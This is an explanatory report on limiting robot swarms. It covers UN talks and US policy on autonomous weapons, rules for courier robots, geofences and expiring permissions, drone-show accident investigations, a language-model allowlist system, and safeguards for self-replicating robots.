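The person who orders the attack has to judge its overall effect, because no single drone has the necessary information. The ICRC's delegate took a similar view in the UN weapons talks, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). For the three bridges, the commander could allow the swarm to destroy only one, and the drones would need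 a reliable way to claim that single permission before acting.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft discussed by a group of government experts at the talks, proposed restrictions on the number of attacks a system could make on its own, and on their duration, area and types of target. A later version omitted the number, and the ICRC and several countries asked for it to be restored. The draft described a weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons", so a swarm might count as one system with one limit. If each drone counted as its own system, a limit of one attack per system would allow ten drones to make ten attacks.

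### The missing rule at the hospital door

The same thing can happen without weapons. Suppose 20 courier robots arrive at a hospital with parcels. Each one keeps at least 1 metre from people and waits 3 metres from the door until a member of staff collects its parcel. The half-circle 3 metres from the door is about 9.4 metres long, so 20 robots, each 0.5 metres wide, fill it when they stand side by side.

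A nurse leaving with a patient in a wheelchair finds the door blocked by a closed line of robots. Every robot has obeyed its instructions, but they cannot back away because people are waiting behind them, so they stand still. Even ten evenly spaced robots would leave gaps of only about 0.4 metres, too narrow for a wheelchair.

One possible remedy is to make each robot stay 2 metres from every other robot. This would open gaps in the line, but a second row could stand behind the gaps, and two couriers could no longer pass each other on an ordinary pavement. The missing rule has to describe what the group must achieve:

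> Within 10 metres of a marked entrance, all robots, whoever owns them, must together leave a clear path at least 2 metres wide from the door to the street. No more than four may wait there at once. A robot may enter only after reserving a place, and must stay out if it receives no answer. If robots block the path, those nearest the street must leave first.

The reservation matters because robots can arrive together. If three are waiting and two more arrive at once, both newcomers count three and enter, bringing the total to five. A small device at the door could prevent this by giving out four places. If the device failed, parcels would arrive late but the door would stay clear.

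The limit must also apply to all companies together, because four companies with four robots each would otherwise bring 16. Couriers over the limit need somewhere to wait, and if they gather at the bus stop next door, they will block that instead. It would be better for robots to reserve a place before they leave the depot.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out how a group will behave from the rules its individual robots follow. A standard should therefore state the result the group must achieve, such as how it behaves at a door, and require a trial with the full group.

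### What does meaningful human control require?

People debating weapons usually call adequate human involvement "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it implies that pressing a button is not enough. If one operator has a minute to decide on 20 attacks proposed by a swarm, a human still decides on every attack, but with an average of only three seconds to think about each.

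Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the summary of a 2016 UN meeting, which found it unclear how people could keep meaningful control over swarms of autonomous weapons. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it was possible, as long as people control the swarm as a whole. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked governments to ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

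Governments disagree mainly about when a person must exercise control. At the UN talks, Singapore objected to wording that seemed to require human control throughout an operation, because an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat. Israel argued that people could exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Canada also accepted indirect control before an attack. But Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

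The dispute extended to word order. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", which Israel thought could suggest constant human control of the weapon. The chair changed it to "control and human judgement", which the United Kingdom and Israel supported. Greece also accepted the change, but for nearly the opposite reason, because it thought the new text made clear that humans exercise the control.

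Humans probably have to control a swarm through decisions made before the attack, since nobody can direct each robot. Relying on those decisions is much easier to justify against an incoming missile over the sea than when a swarm searches a town for an hour. In the town, more can change after the last human decision, and the robots make more choices that could together cause harm.

### The UN decision of November 2026

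The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers. Countries that want a treaty argue that existing law is too general and places duties on people and states, not on machines. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It also wants each state to choose its own methods of control and argues that autonomous weapons can make it easier to follow the laws of war, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

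In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a report that said human control and judgement were necessary to comply with international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed this but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These properties matter especially for swarms, since behaviour that emerges from many interactions is hard to predict or trace to a cause.

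By then, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for binding rules, according to Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Türk wanted to ban systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Such a ban could cover some swarms that are controlled as a group, even if each drone's program were simple.

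The United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules when a conference on the convention opened in Geneva in November, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The conference ended with a decision in the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a detailed account by a treaty supporter. Most countries had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Under the final text, countries are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

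Countries will continue the talks until 2028 and have not decided whether the rules will be binding, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Løvold saw the outcome as a failure because the need for consensus lets any country block binding rules.

This judgement is somewhat harsh. The previous mandate was only for "elements of an instrument", and the new one is for the instrument itself, which is a small step forward. But countries could spend the two years writing a text that mostly repeats existing law.

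### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 sets out the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons (the government now also calls the department the Department of War). The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

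The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must generally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

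The Air Force calls Golden Horde semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons usually do not need the senior reviews. The directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Air Force's account of Golden Horde fits this definition, because people chose the targets beforehand.

The chair of the UN group drew a similar line but emphasised what a weapon can do rather than what its designers intend. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between targeting a particular formation that military planners have identified and letting the weapon choose its own targets from a general class. A weapon that can make that choice fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon.

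The difference could matter for a later version of Golden Horde whose software could search for any vehicle of a certain type. The UN description would cover that version even if commanders planned to use it only against targets they had chosen. The UN approach is safer for weapons that a software update can change, because commanders can revise their plans more easily than they can remove a capability. But it might also cover many weapons that armed forces always use under close supervision.

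### What could a technical standard add?

The UN texts and the US directive leave important words open. A commander and a critic can disagree indefinitely about what level of human judgement is "appropriate". A technical standard could not settle the moral question, but it could turn parts of it into requirements that engineers can test:

- **Approval:** the system records who approved each behaviour and what limits that person set.
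- **Expiry:** permission to attack ends after a fixed time, so that an old decision does not apply to a bus that has returned to civilian use.
- **Shared limits:** a limit on attacks applies to the swarm as a whole, and a drone that loses contact cannot assume that part of the allowance is still available.
- **Workload:** trials measure how many decisions an operator can make per minute before mistakes increase.

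The record of approvals would restore some of the traceability that the September report left out. As with other soft law, countries could adopt such a standard without first agreeing on a treaty, and defence ministries could require it in their contracts.

Other countries would have trouble checking compliance. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data, and few armed forces would reveal the limits they give their weapons. A ministry could therefore claim that its swarm met the standard without letting outsiders verify this.

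A standard also cannot set every numerical limit in advance. Engineers can test whether permission to attack expires after ten minutes, but whether ten minutes is short enough depends on the target, the place and the people nearby. If the standard fixed one time limit for every mission, commanders might treat any attack within it as acceptable. A safer standard would require a time limit and have the person who authorises each attack set and justify its length.

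Civilian rules are easier to standardise. A city can publish the width of the path and the number of waiting places at each hospital entrance, and anyone can see whether the robots leave enough room. The law could require operators to keep entrances clear, and the standard could specify the reservation messages and a trial with 20 robots and a wheelchair.

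## How can a swarm be confined to its purpose?

A courier swarm could keep every hospital entrance clear and still film residents for an advertising company. Rules about how robots behave near people do not prevent this, since a robot can film from a proper distance. A purpose limit would forbid it, but "delivering parcels" is too vague for a robot to follow or an inspector to check, so engineers have to break the purpose into parts that someone can measure.

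| Part | Example for the courier swarm | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Pavements in one district | Compare the robots' position records with a map |
| Time | 8 am to 4 pm | Look for robots moving outside those hours |
| Task | Carry closed parcels from the depot to an address | Match each trip with an order |
| Payload | One locked box of up to 10 kilograms | Weigh some robots and look for added equipment |
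| Number | 200 listed robots | Compare the identities of robots on the street with the list |
| Data | Delete camera images after 30 seconds | Examine the robots' memory and measure what they transmit |

Robots can check limits on place and time themselves because they already have a positioning system and a clock. Limits on the task are harder to check, because a trip to somebody's door looks the same whether the robot is delivering a parcel or studying the house. Limits on data are even harder, because courier robots need cameras to avoid pedestrians, so the limits have to apply to what they keep and send. A courier robot's safety messages take 16,000 bits per second, while video often takes more than a million, so an inspector with a radio receiver could notice even an encrypted live feed. But the inspector would miss video that the robot stored and transferred by cable at the depot.

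### Intended purpose in law

Product law has a related idea called intended purpose. The EU's AI Act defines it as the use a provider intends for its system, as set out in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system must consider the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

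These rules bind companies but don't limit what the robot can do. A courier robot whose manual restricts it to parcels will still film a street if someone instructs it to, and the authorities may find out months later. A draft bill from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) goes further. It would let the government specify mandatory safety features for drones, which it defines to include software and configuration. The government could use that power to require a working limit in the drone's program as well as a warning in its manual.

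### Geographical boundaries

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a machine compares with its own position. An operator draws a polygon around the permitted area, and software sends the coordinates of its corners to every robot. Each robot then checks several times a second whether it is inside. One common method is to extend an imaginary line from the robot's position in any direction and count how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. The robot is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

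The robot also needs a way to respond when it crosses the boundary. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), an Australian accident investigation, describes how the drones in a Melbourne light show responded. A drone that crossed the geofence turned back towards its launch point. If it stayed outside, it shut down its motors and fell.

A courier robot can simply stop, but it has to start braking early because it needs 1.05 metres to stop and ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres. If the error is up to 5 metres, the robot must brake about 6 metres before the legal boundary. This works at the edge of a district, but many pavements are less than 6 metres wide, so the same system could not keep a courier off the road. Corrections from a stationary receiver nearby reduced the Melbourne drones' error to centimetres. Couriers could use the same method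 or recognise the kerb with their cameras.

A response that suits one stray robot may not suit a group. During the show in July 2023, the 500 Melbourne drones met winds of more than twice their published limit. Drones collided, several crossed the geofence, and 427 ended up in the harbour. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, so the ATSB expected that sending all 500 back to the launch point at once would cause collisions. For courier robots, the main danger would be a blockage, because 50 of them stopping at the same point on the boundary would fill the pavement.

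Location limits can also endanger people nearby. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated an accident in which a drone in return-home mode hovered above a vehicle near a restricted zone. The pilot grabbed the landing gear to move the drone, but it held its position. A propeller then seriously injured his hand as he tried to remove the batteries. He could have landed the drone by leaving return-home mode. A courier robot that stops at a boundary should therefore let people push it out of the way.

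### The Orlando accident

A geofence protects people only if someone has put it in the right place. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a 500-drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several drones collided soon after take-off, and one of them, weighing about a kilogram, hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and seriously injured him. A swarm would also depend on settings that people load before it starts, although a light show is not itself a swarm.

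WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports the investigators' final findings. The centre point in the show software was about 5 metres from the intended location, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, some of which crossed. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, enough to move a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

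The geofence had two faults. Sky Elements had reduced the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the 7-degree error had also put the fence too close to the audience. The same mistake had therefore misplaced both the flight paths and the safeguard that should have contained them (a common-cause failure), so a drone could be inside its fence and still be dangerously near the crowd.

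The investigators found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. They also found that the company, Sky Elements, had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings. It has since required such a check and added setup time and training. Checks before launch are especially valuable because there may be no safe way to correct a mistake afterwards. After some drones collided, the pilot judged it safer to let the rest finish the show than to pause it and recover them in mid-air.

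For the courier swarm, the city could publish the boundary separately from the company's delivery plan, so an error in the plan would not change the boundary. Before leaving the depot, each robot could check its measured position against a surveyed marker. It could also report a short code calculated from its settings file. If 198 robots reported one code and two reported another, the operator would know that an update had failed. Matching codes would not show that the settings were right, since all 200 robots could have the same wrong file.

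### Permissions that expire

India has tested a system that makes a drone check for permission before it can fly. Ishwar's *No-permission, no-takeoff policy* reports the first such flight, which two companies made in Tumakuru after new drone rules took effect in December 2018. The operator loads a digital file into the drone. The file identifies the drone and its operator, and sets the area, maximum height, start and end times, and number of take-offs. A digital signature lets the drone detect any change to the file.

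*NPNT Test Tool*, a manual from the Quality Council of India, explains how to test that a drone starts its motors only with a valid permission. The tester gives the drone several faulty permissions, such as one with an invalid signature, one for another drone and one that has expired. Each time, the drone must refuse to start and report the right reason.

The tests are much weaker once the drone is in the air. The tester flies past the boundary on one flight and past the end time on another. To pass, the drone has to record the violation at least once a second, but it does not have to turn back or land. In the manual's example, the drone lands 64 seconds after it first records that its time has run out. Each flight record contains a code from the previous one, so an operator cannot remove a record without leaving a gap.

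The file also has fields for the flight's purpose and payload, but QCI marks them "Unused". The drone can compare its position with a boundary, but it cannot check a description such as "crop survey". A purpose limit therefore needs some way to control what the machine does after it starts.

### Lists of allowed behaviours

One way to confine a swarm to its purpose is an allowlist, a list of permitted actions with all others blocked. It is safer than a list of forbidden actions because its designers do not have to foresee every misuse. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) combines an allowlist with a system that turns ordinary language into instructions for a swarm.

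Suppose an operator says in Spanish, "Wander until you find the target, approach it and turn red". The system handles this in five steps:

1. A translation model converts the speech into English text.
2. A safety filter, which is an AI model that classifies requests, rejects commands that are dangerous or unrelated to the swarm's work.
3. A language model receives the command and the complete list of allowed actions and conditions. It writes a behaviour tree, a plan with branches such as "do these actions in order" or "if this fails, try that".
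4. A checker, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, reads the plan. If the plan has the wrong structure or contains even one unlisted action, the checker rejects all of it.
5. The control software runs an accepted plan.

The language model can therefore propose an action that is not on the list, but cannot make the robots carry it out.

Majeed and Majid first compared eleven fairly small open models on five commands. They then tested the best three on 50 other commands and gave one of them, Falcon3, extra training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and plans. When the instructions contained no worked example, the checker accepted none of Falcon3's 50 plans before this training and 72 percent afterwards. With two worked examples, the training raised the share from 94 to 98 percent.

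These figures measure how often the model followed the format and the list, not how often its plans matched the command. An accepted plan that does the wrong thing is more dangerous than a rejected one, which only makes the operator try again. If an operator told the couriers to avoid the school and the model sent them there, every action in the plan could still be on the list.

Majeed and Majid compared the text of each plan with a reference plan. On one measure of similarity, from 0 to 1, the extra training raised the score for plans produced without examples from 0.267 to 0.663. They did not run the plans to count how many achieved the operator's aim, and similarity can't establish this, because a plan can work despite different wording or fail because one important word differs. They also did not test the safety filter separately, for instance with commands written to deceive it.

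The study involved no physical robots, so it leaves open how well the system would cope with unreliable sensors, lost messages, low batteries and delays. Majeed and Majid recommend the system only for research, teaching and controlled settings. For real deployment, they would add geofences, emergency stops, monitoring while the robots run, and human approval of sensitive tasks. Translating a spoken command took about four seconds on average, long enough for a courier to travel 6 metres, so an emergency stop should not depend on this system.

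An allowlist for couriers would also have to limit how each action is carried out. If the list allowed "move" without a maximum speed, a plan could send robots along the pavement faster than 1.5 metres per second.

### An eight-hour permission for the courier swarm

The courier swarm could combine all three methods. At 8 am the city sends each robot a signed permission that expires at 4 pm. The permission contains the boundary, the allowed actions, the weight limit, the rule on camera images and the identities of the 200 robots. Each robot checks the signature the same way it authenticates messages, then checks its own identity, position and clock against the permission.

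The robots cannot all stop when their permission expires at 4 pm, because some might be in the middle of a road, so they need to plan ahead. If the farthest address is 900 metres from the depot, a round trip takes 20 minutes at full speed, or perhaps 40 with crossings and waiting. A robot should therefore refuse a parcel for that address after 3:20 pm. If it is delayed anyway, the expired permission should still let it return to the depot or a marked parking place, but not make another delivery.

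A shared deadline can also cause a queue at the depot. If the door admits one robot every ten seconds, 200 robots that return together need more than half an hour to get in, and the queue blocks the pavement. The city could instead divide the robots into four groups of 50 whose permissions end ten minutes apart. Each group would take a little over eight minutes to enter.

A robot that loses contact at noon can keep working through a short radio failure because it carries the permission in its memory. But if the city withdraws the permission at 12:05 pm, that robot may continue for almost four hours. Permissions that lasted only 15 minutes would reduce the delay, but a network failure of that length would then halt the whole swarm. One compromise is to issue eight-hour permissions for ordinary deliveries and 15-minute permissions for riskier tasks, such as entering a crowded market. Robots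 could also stop automatically when they lose contact, but that has its own dangers.

The limit on numbers has a similar weakness. If a robot disappears and the city authorises a spare, the missing robot's permission is still valid until 4 pm, so there could be 201 couriers for a few hours.

Suppose the owner wants the couriers to photograph potholes for a road contractor. The robots already have cameras, but "save a street image" is not on their list of permitted actions, so they reject the instruction even if it comes from the owner's computer. The owner has to ask the city for a new permission. The city might allow ten robots to do this for a week, provided they photograph only the road surface. It should also require a trial alongside normal deliveries, because a robot that stops to take a picture may block those behind it.

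### Can permitted actions add up to a forbidden use?

Actions on the list may be harmless individually but harmful in combination. Couriers might be allowed to tell nearby robots where they have detected a person, so that those robots slow down. If the company kept these messages from all 200 robots, it could reconstruct a resident's walk from home to a clinic, even though no robot had followed the resident. CommandSwarm's checker would not prevent this, because it examines the actions in a plan and not their combined result.

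The city could require robots to delete such messages after ten seconds, which is long enough to avoid a collision, but someone has to think of the misuse first. The review group that Winfield and colleagues propose could help, because residents may notice a privacy risk that engineers miss, and the group's concerns would go into the swarm's specification. An allowlist only reduces the number of things a swarm can do, so people still have to test whether the remaining combinations are acceptable.

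### Can owners remove the limits?

An owner can work on the robots in a depot, with plenty of time and tools. Manufacturers can fit a chip that blocks software without a valid signature from starting, but a determined owner may be able to replace the chip. The owner could also set a robot's clock back to keep its permission from expiring, unless the robot measures time with a counter the owner cannot reset.

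Technical limits work better against people in a hurry than against criminals. At the Melbourne show, the mast of a moored boat stood in the drones' way, so the pilot raised the flight path, taking the show to 126 metres, above the 120-metre limit in the company's approval. The pilot noticed, but went ahead after a colleague said the surrounding buildings gave some shielding. The ATSB found that breaking operating limits did not contribute to the accident. Still, a signed height limit in the drones would have forced the crew to change the show, get permission or cancel.

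A city also needs inspections and penalties to counter deliberate tampering. It could check robots' permissions by radio on the street and seize any robot without a valid one. Owners should still be able to change some of the software, because they may need to repair a fault after the manufacturer has gone out of business. Locking only the part that enforces the permission would let them repair the rest.

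### Do tight limits defeat the point of a swarm?

A swarm is useful partly because its robots have no fixed roles. As Winfield and colleagues explain, a swarm can reorganise itself and tolerate the failure of individual robots. A permission that restricted each courier to a single street would remove this advantage, since no other robot could take over when one broke down. The limits should apply to the swarm as a whole and let the robots divide up the work.

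Some conflicts would remain. If a burst pipe flooded a street and the only dry route ran outside the district for 50 metres, the couriers would have to stop at the boundary. The city could prepare a wider permission for such cases, valid for two hours each time an official signed it. Officials might renew it out of habit, but each renewal would at least leave a record of who approved it.

A swarm that handles parcels can wait for an official with little harm. A search-and-rescue swarm in a collapsed building may have no radio contact, and someone could die because of a delay. That swarm needs broader limits from the start, so its designers have to test many more situations before anyone uses it.

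## Does robot self-replication need a limit, and how would one work?

A city can permit 200 delivery robots and check their identities on the street. This would be harder if the robots could build more robots, because their number could grow between inspections. No delivery robot can build others, but several laboratories have built machines that assemble copies of themselves from parts people provide. Scientists have discussed limits on such machines since the 1980s.

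### What counts as self-replication?

People often confuse self-replication with three other abilities, none of which increases the number of machines. In self-assembly, existing machines join to form a larger one. The FloatForm boats that Nandi describes do this on water.

Some robots can also rearrange their modules. Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, describes "legged metamachines" from Northwestern University. Each module is a sphere with a motor, a battery, a computer and a pair of arms. One module can roll and jump, and several together can run. A machine that loses a limb can work out a new way to move, but it can't make a new module.

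Operators routinely copy software onto existing robots, such as when they update all 200 couriers overnight. A malicious program might spread through the swarm much faster than any robot could build another, but it could never control more than the 200 existing robots. Signed updates protect against such a program, but a limit on building robots would not.

A self-replication cap concerns robots building new robots, but machines differ in how much of that work they do. A robot that joins five finished modules into a copy of itself may be unable to make a motor. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes assembly from existing parts as the simplest form of self-replication and only one part of true self-construction.

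### What have machines built so far?

Engineers are interested in self-replication partly because it could speed up construction. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how long robots would take to build a cube from small blocks (*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, 2022). If the cube's sides double in length, one robot needs about 16 times as long, because it must carry eight times as many blocks about twice as far. If the number of robots also doubles, the job takes only about eight times as long. The team showed self-replication only in simulation.

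Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, of the same laboratory, later demonstrated it with real robots. *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* describes their inchworm-like robot, which stacked eight modules to make a second one. When the first robot could no longer reach the place for the next module, the unfinished robot moved closer. The two then built a small beam together. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) presents a newer design, MILAbot, which is meant to assemble more MILAbots eventually.

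In the most recent demonstration, from October 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a robot "seal" from five identical modules, each with its own battery, controller and two motors (*Robotic Budding*, 2026). An operator steered the seal towards five spare modules, which attached to it by magnets. The spare modules folded into a second seal, broke away and moved on command. A three-module "trilobite" also produced a copy. The team reports one success with each design and has not tested whether a copy can make another copy.

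*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with bar-shaped modules that each cost more than 200 dollars in materials. Six bars joined and folded into a pyramid, which picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick. Such a robot could then help other bars form a new pyramid, and did so in three of the last ten attempts. An operator controlled the bars throughout. In 2,000 simulations, the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. They formed the flat shape that comes before the pyramid in 44 percent of the runs, but never formed the pyramid.

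Two older machines needed less steering. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes a Lego robot that followed lines on the ground, found four prebuilt sections and assembled them into a working copy of itself. Weiss reported in Science News that a stack of fist-sized cubes at Cornell University copied itself. According to The Engineer's *Replicating robots*, every cube contained the complete program for replication, so the stack did not have to copy software.

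Xenobots, tiny swimming clumps of frog cells, have produced the most generations. As they move around a dish, they push loose cells into piles, and a pile of about 50 cells can become a new xenobot. Round xenobots usually produced one new generation before dying out, according to Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021). An AI program then found that a C-shaped parent would gather cells better, and this design reached four generations.

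| Machine | What people supplied | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes | Finished cubes, each with a motor, a processor and the program | Weiss; The Engineer |
| Lego robot | Four prebuilt sections, lines to follow and the program | *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* |
| MIT inchworm | Eight finished modules fed in by hand, a power connection and commands from a central computer | Smith and colleagues |
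| Seal | Five finished modules and the steering | Zhang and colleagues |
| Xenobots | Loose frog cells, a dish and hand-shaped C-shaped parents | Science News; University of Vermont (2021) |

None of these machines made its own parts, so they are far from being autonomous replicators. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, uses this term for a device that carries the instructions for copying itself as well as the equipment to process materials and make the copy.

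### From grey goo to guidelines

Concern about self-replicating machines predates these robots. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex. He thought it could end poverty but warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster", as Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

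In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler applied the idea to molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects with molecule-sized machines. If such machines could copy themselves from natural materials, they might turn the Earth into a mass of tiny robots, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in Wired magazine in 2000 against developing this technology at all. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

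The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in response to Drexler's book, preferred guidelines to a ban. It held a workshop in California in February 1999 and published the first public version of the guidelines in June 2000. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Replicating machines should also leave a record of their copying, and designers could set a date for them to stop working.

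Few organisations are known to have adopted the guidelines. The first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company whose chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies to require a pledge of adherence (Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000)). Zyvex's support was hardly independent, because two of its scientists, Freitas and Merkle, had helped write the guidelines. Jacobstein's history of the drafts lists many workshops and conference talks but names no company or government agency that adopted them. He admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

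No one is known to have enforced the guidelines. Under the 2006 version, researchers, companies and governments were supposed to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein wrote that the guidelines would eventually have to become specific enough to support legal enforcement, perhaps with random inspections, insurance requirements and penalties.

An attempt to involve Congress also achieved little. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards, including for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts join together but don't multiply, was feasible for manufacturing.

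The institute later helped write consensus standards at ISO, the international standards body. It called the process "glacial" because ISO had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology" after three years (Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*).

### Counters and quotas

If a population of self-replicating robots starts with one machine and doubles every day, it reaches 1,024 after 10 days, about a million after 20 and about a billion after 30. A limit that takes effect only after people notice a problem may therefore come too late.

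A generation counter is a number that each machine carries. The machine gives each copy a number one lower than its own, and a machine with the number zero cannot make copies. If the first machine starts at five and every machine makes two copies, the total is:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63

The counter limits the number of generations, but not how many copies each machine makes. If each made ten, one machine would become 111,111 after five generations, so a standard would have to limit both.

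Counters can also fail. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 has a broken counter and can keep building. The chance that at least one of the 62 copies can build past the cap is then 1 − 0.999⁶², or about 6 percent. With ten generations there are 2,046 copies, and the chance rises to 87 percent. One faulty copy may be enough to defeat the limit, because it could pass the fault on to all its descendants.

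This calculation assumes that the counters fail independently. A mistake in the program that all the machines share would be a common-cause failure.

The Foresight guidelines recommend a partial remedy, which is to encrypt a machine's building plans so that any copying error scrambles them and the damaged copy would probably fail to build anything. This would not help if a person removed the counter on purpose. Experience with genetically modified crops also suggests caution about built-in switches. Freitas and Merkle report only limited success for "terminator technology", which researchers developed to keep these crops from spreading their genes to related plants.

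A quota limits the total number of machines instead of the number of generations, but the machines need an accurate count of the current total. Suppose a city allows 200 robots, 150 exist, and a radio failure splits them into two groups. Each group calculates that it may build 50 more, so the total could reach 250. The city could prevent this by issuing 50 single-use digital permits and requiring a robot to use one for each copy. But a robot with altered software could ignore the permits, just as it could a counter.

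### Parts and instructions from outside

A stronger limit is to design the robots to need a part they cannot make. Freitas and Merkle call this a "vitamin architecture", because animals also need vitamins that their bodies cannot produce. If every new robot needs a special chip and people supply only 62, the first robot can have at most 62 descendants, even if every generation counter fails.

A steady supply of chips also limits how fast the population can grow. If a factory ships ten chips a day, one robot can become at most 301 after 30 days, rather than a billion, no matter how quickly the robots work or how many copies each one tries to make.

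Withholding a part, such as a chip, is a stronger limit than a counter, mainly because a machine whose chips don't arrive makes no copies, while one with a broken counter can make too many. The limit also holds if robots absorb parts from other robots, which Wyder and colleagues showed they can do, because a robot that takes a chip from another can build a new machine but leaves the old one without a chip.

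The limit can still fail if someone steals chips, finds a substitute or designs a robot that can make them. It would also be weak if anyone could order the chip online. The part must be one the robot physically cannot work without. A motor meets this condition, but a city certificate does not, because a courier robot can still drive down the pavement without one.

People can limit copying by withholding instructions as well as parts. In a "broadcast architecture", the machines do not store the plans for building a copy. A transmitter sends them instructions as they work, so copying stops if the transmissions stop. The MIT system that Abdel-Rahman and colleagues simulated is similar in that a central computer gives each robot one task at a time. The researchers chose this design to keep the robots simple, but it also means a robot cut off from the computer would get no further building tasks.

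Broadcasting instructions lets people halt all the machines quickly, while withholding a part may not if the robots have a stockpile. The main weakness of broadcasting is that an attacker could record the instructions and play them back from another transmitter. The machines could accept only signed and recent messages and delete each one after use, but a machine with altered software might keep them. An attacker cannot copy a withheld chip by recording a signal, so designers have good reason to use both methods.

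Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more robust and adaptable, but they think central control probably makes artificial replicators safer. A swarm could have a central transmitter that controls only the building of new robots, just as it can have a city issue its certificates.

### Is it too early for a rule?

One argument against a limit is that the technology it would regulate doesn't exist yet. Lewis (2009) argued that self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away and that nobody needed guidelines before starting the basic research. By contrast, the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 were discussing experiments that people could already do. Lewis also cites the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who complained that nearly half of the Foresight guidelines dealt with self-replication even though the guidelines treated it as unnecessary.

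Some people who build replicating machines are not worried either. Hod Lipson, whose lab built the Cornell cubes and the seal, said that runaway replication would not be an issue as long as robots needed people to make their parts (Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*). Joshua Bongard, a leader of the xenobot research, told the University of Vermont that xenobots were easy to extinguish and that pandemics and climate change were greater risks.

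Early restrictions can also block useful work. Freitas and Merkle quote an account of a General Electric scientist who engineered a microbe to eat oil. US authorities banned the use of engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. The ban delayed the use of bacteria to clean up pollution by a few years, until scientists improved oil-eating microbes without genetic engineering.

The opposite answer, which follows from Collingridge's dilemma, is that limits are easiest to build in before robots can replicate themselves. An engineer designing a module can make it need a part supplied from outside, but once modules are on sale, owners who want to build more robots have a reason to refuse that change.

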